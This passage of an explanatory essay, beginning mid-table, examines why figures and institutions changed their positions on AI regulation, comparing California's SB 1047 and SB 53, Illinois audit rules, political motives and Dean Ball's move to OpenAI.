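| Sam Altman | None: proposed licensing in 2023 | Against prior approval in 2025, for a slowdown in 2026 | A new president and more competitors, then the alarms of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Backed SB 1047 but disliked enforcement before harm | Wants the government able to block releases | Mythos, and its own rise in the market |
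| Trump administration | Rules hold back innovation | Voluntary review, no licensing | Mythos |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Cost and liability for start-ups | Still opposed, with money behind it | The bills became milder |
| Yann LeCun | Catastrophe improbable | The same | Nothing |

Differences between the bills explain much of this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 requires developers only to disclose whether they can shut a model down, while SB 1047 would have required them to be able to. Suppose someone would support SB 1047 only if they put the risk above 5%, and SB 53 only if they put it above 1% (invented figures). If they estimated the risk at 2%, they would oppose SB 1047 and support SB 53 without changing their mind about anything.

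California's SB 1047 would have required yearly audits by outsiders. The state's later bill, SB 53, originally included a similar requirement, starting in 2030, but legislators removed it in the bill's last weeks in 2025. In July 2026, three months after Mythos, Illinois enacted yearly audits that start in 2028. The timing suggests that evidence of danger made lawmakers more willing to require audits, but the difference may also be because Illinois has a different governor and far fewer AI companies to offend.

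Politics is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Newsom may run for president in 2028, and Jim Steyer, founder of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said, "He needs money from the tech industry." That gives Newsom a motive for the veto, though his voters' distrust of AI companies also gives him a motive for the signature. Trump spoke more favorably of guardrails around the midterm elections, but he was still talking about managing AI's bad side on 19 November, after the elections were over.

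Ball's move to OpenAI can't explain his change of view. He told Axios about the move on 18 June 2026 (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026) and started on 6 July, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). By then he had supported SB 53 for most of a year, including while OpenAI was asking Newsom for a way around it. His later opinions deserve more caution because he now leads a team that shapes the company's policy on frontier AI.

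Supporters can also accept less than they think necessary for political reasons. Wiener's allies had called SB 1047 the bare minimum, but a year later Wiener himself carried a bill without its provisions on liability, audits and shutdown. He was presumably no less worried, but he wanted a law that the governor would sign. Opponents can sometimes accept more regulation than they like for the same kind of reason.

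Ball also pointed out in September 2025 that there had been no catastrophe in the year since the veto that SB 1047 would have prevented. Supporters who had said California couldn't wait should take that seriously, but one year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Someone who thought yearly risks of 1% and 10% equally likely would be about 52% confident in the lower figure after such a year. Capabilities are a better guide because they change much faster. Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face and the first American restrictions on a model before its release all came in the year after Ball's remark.
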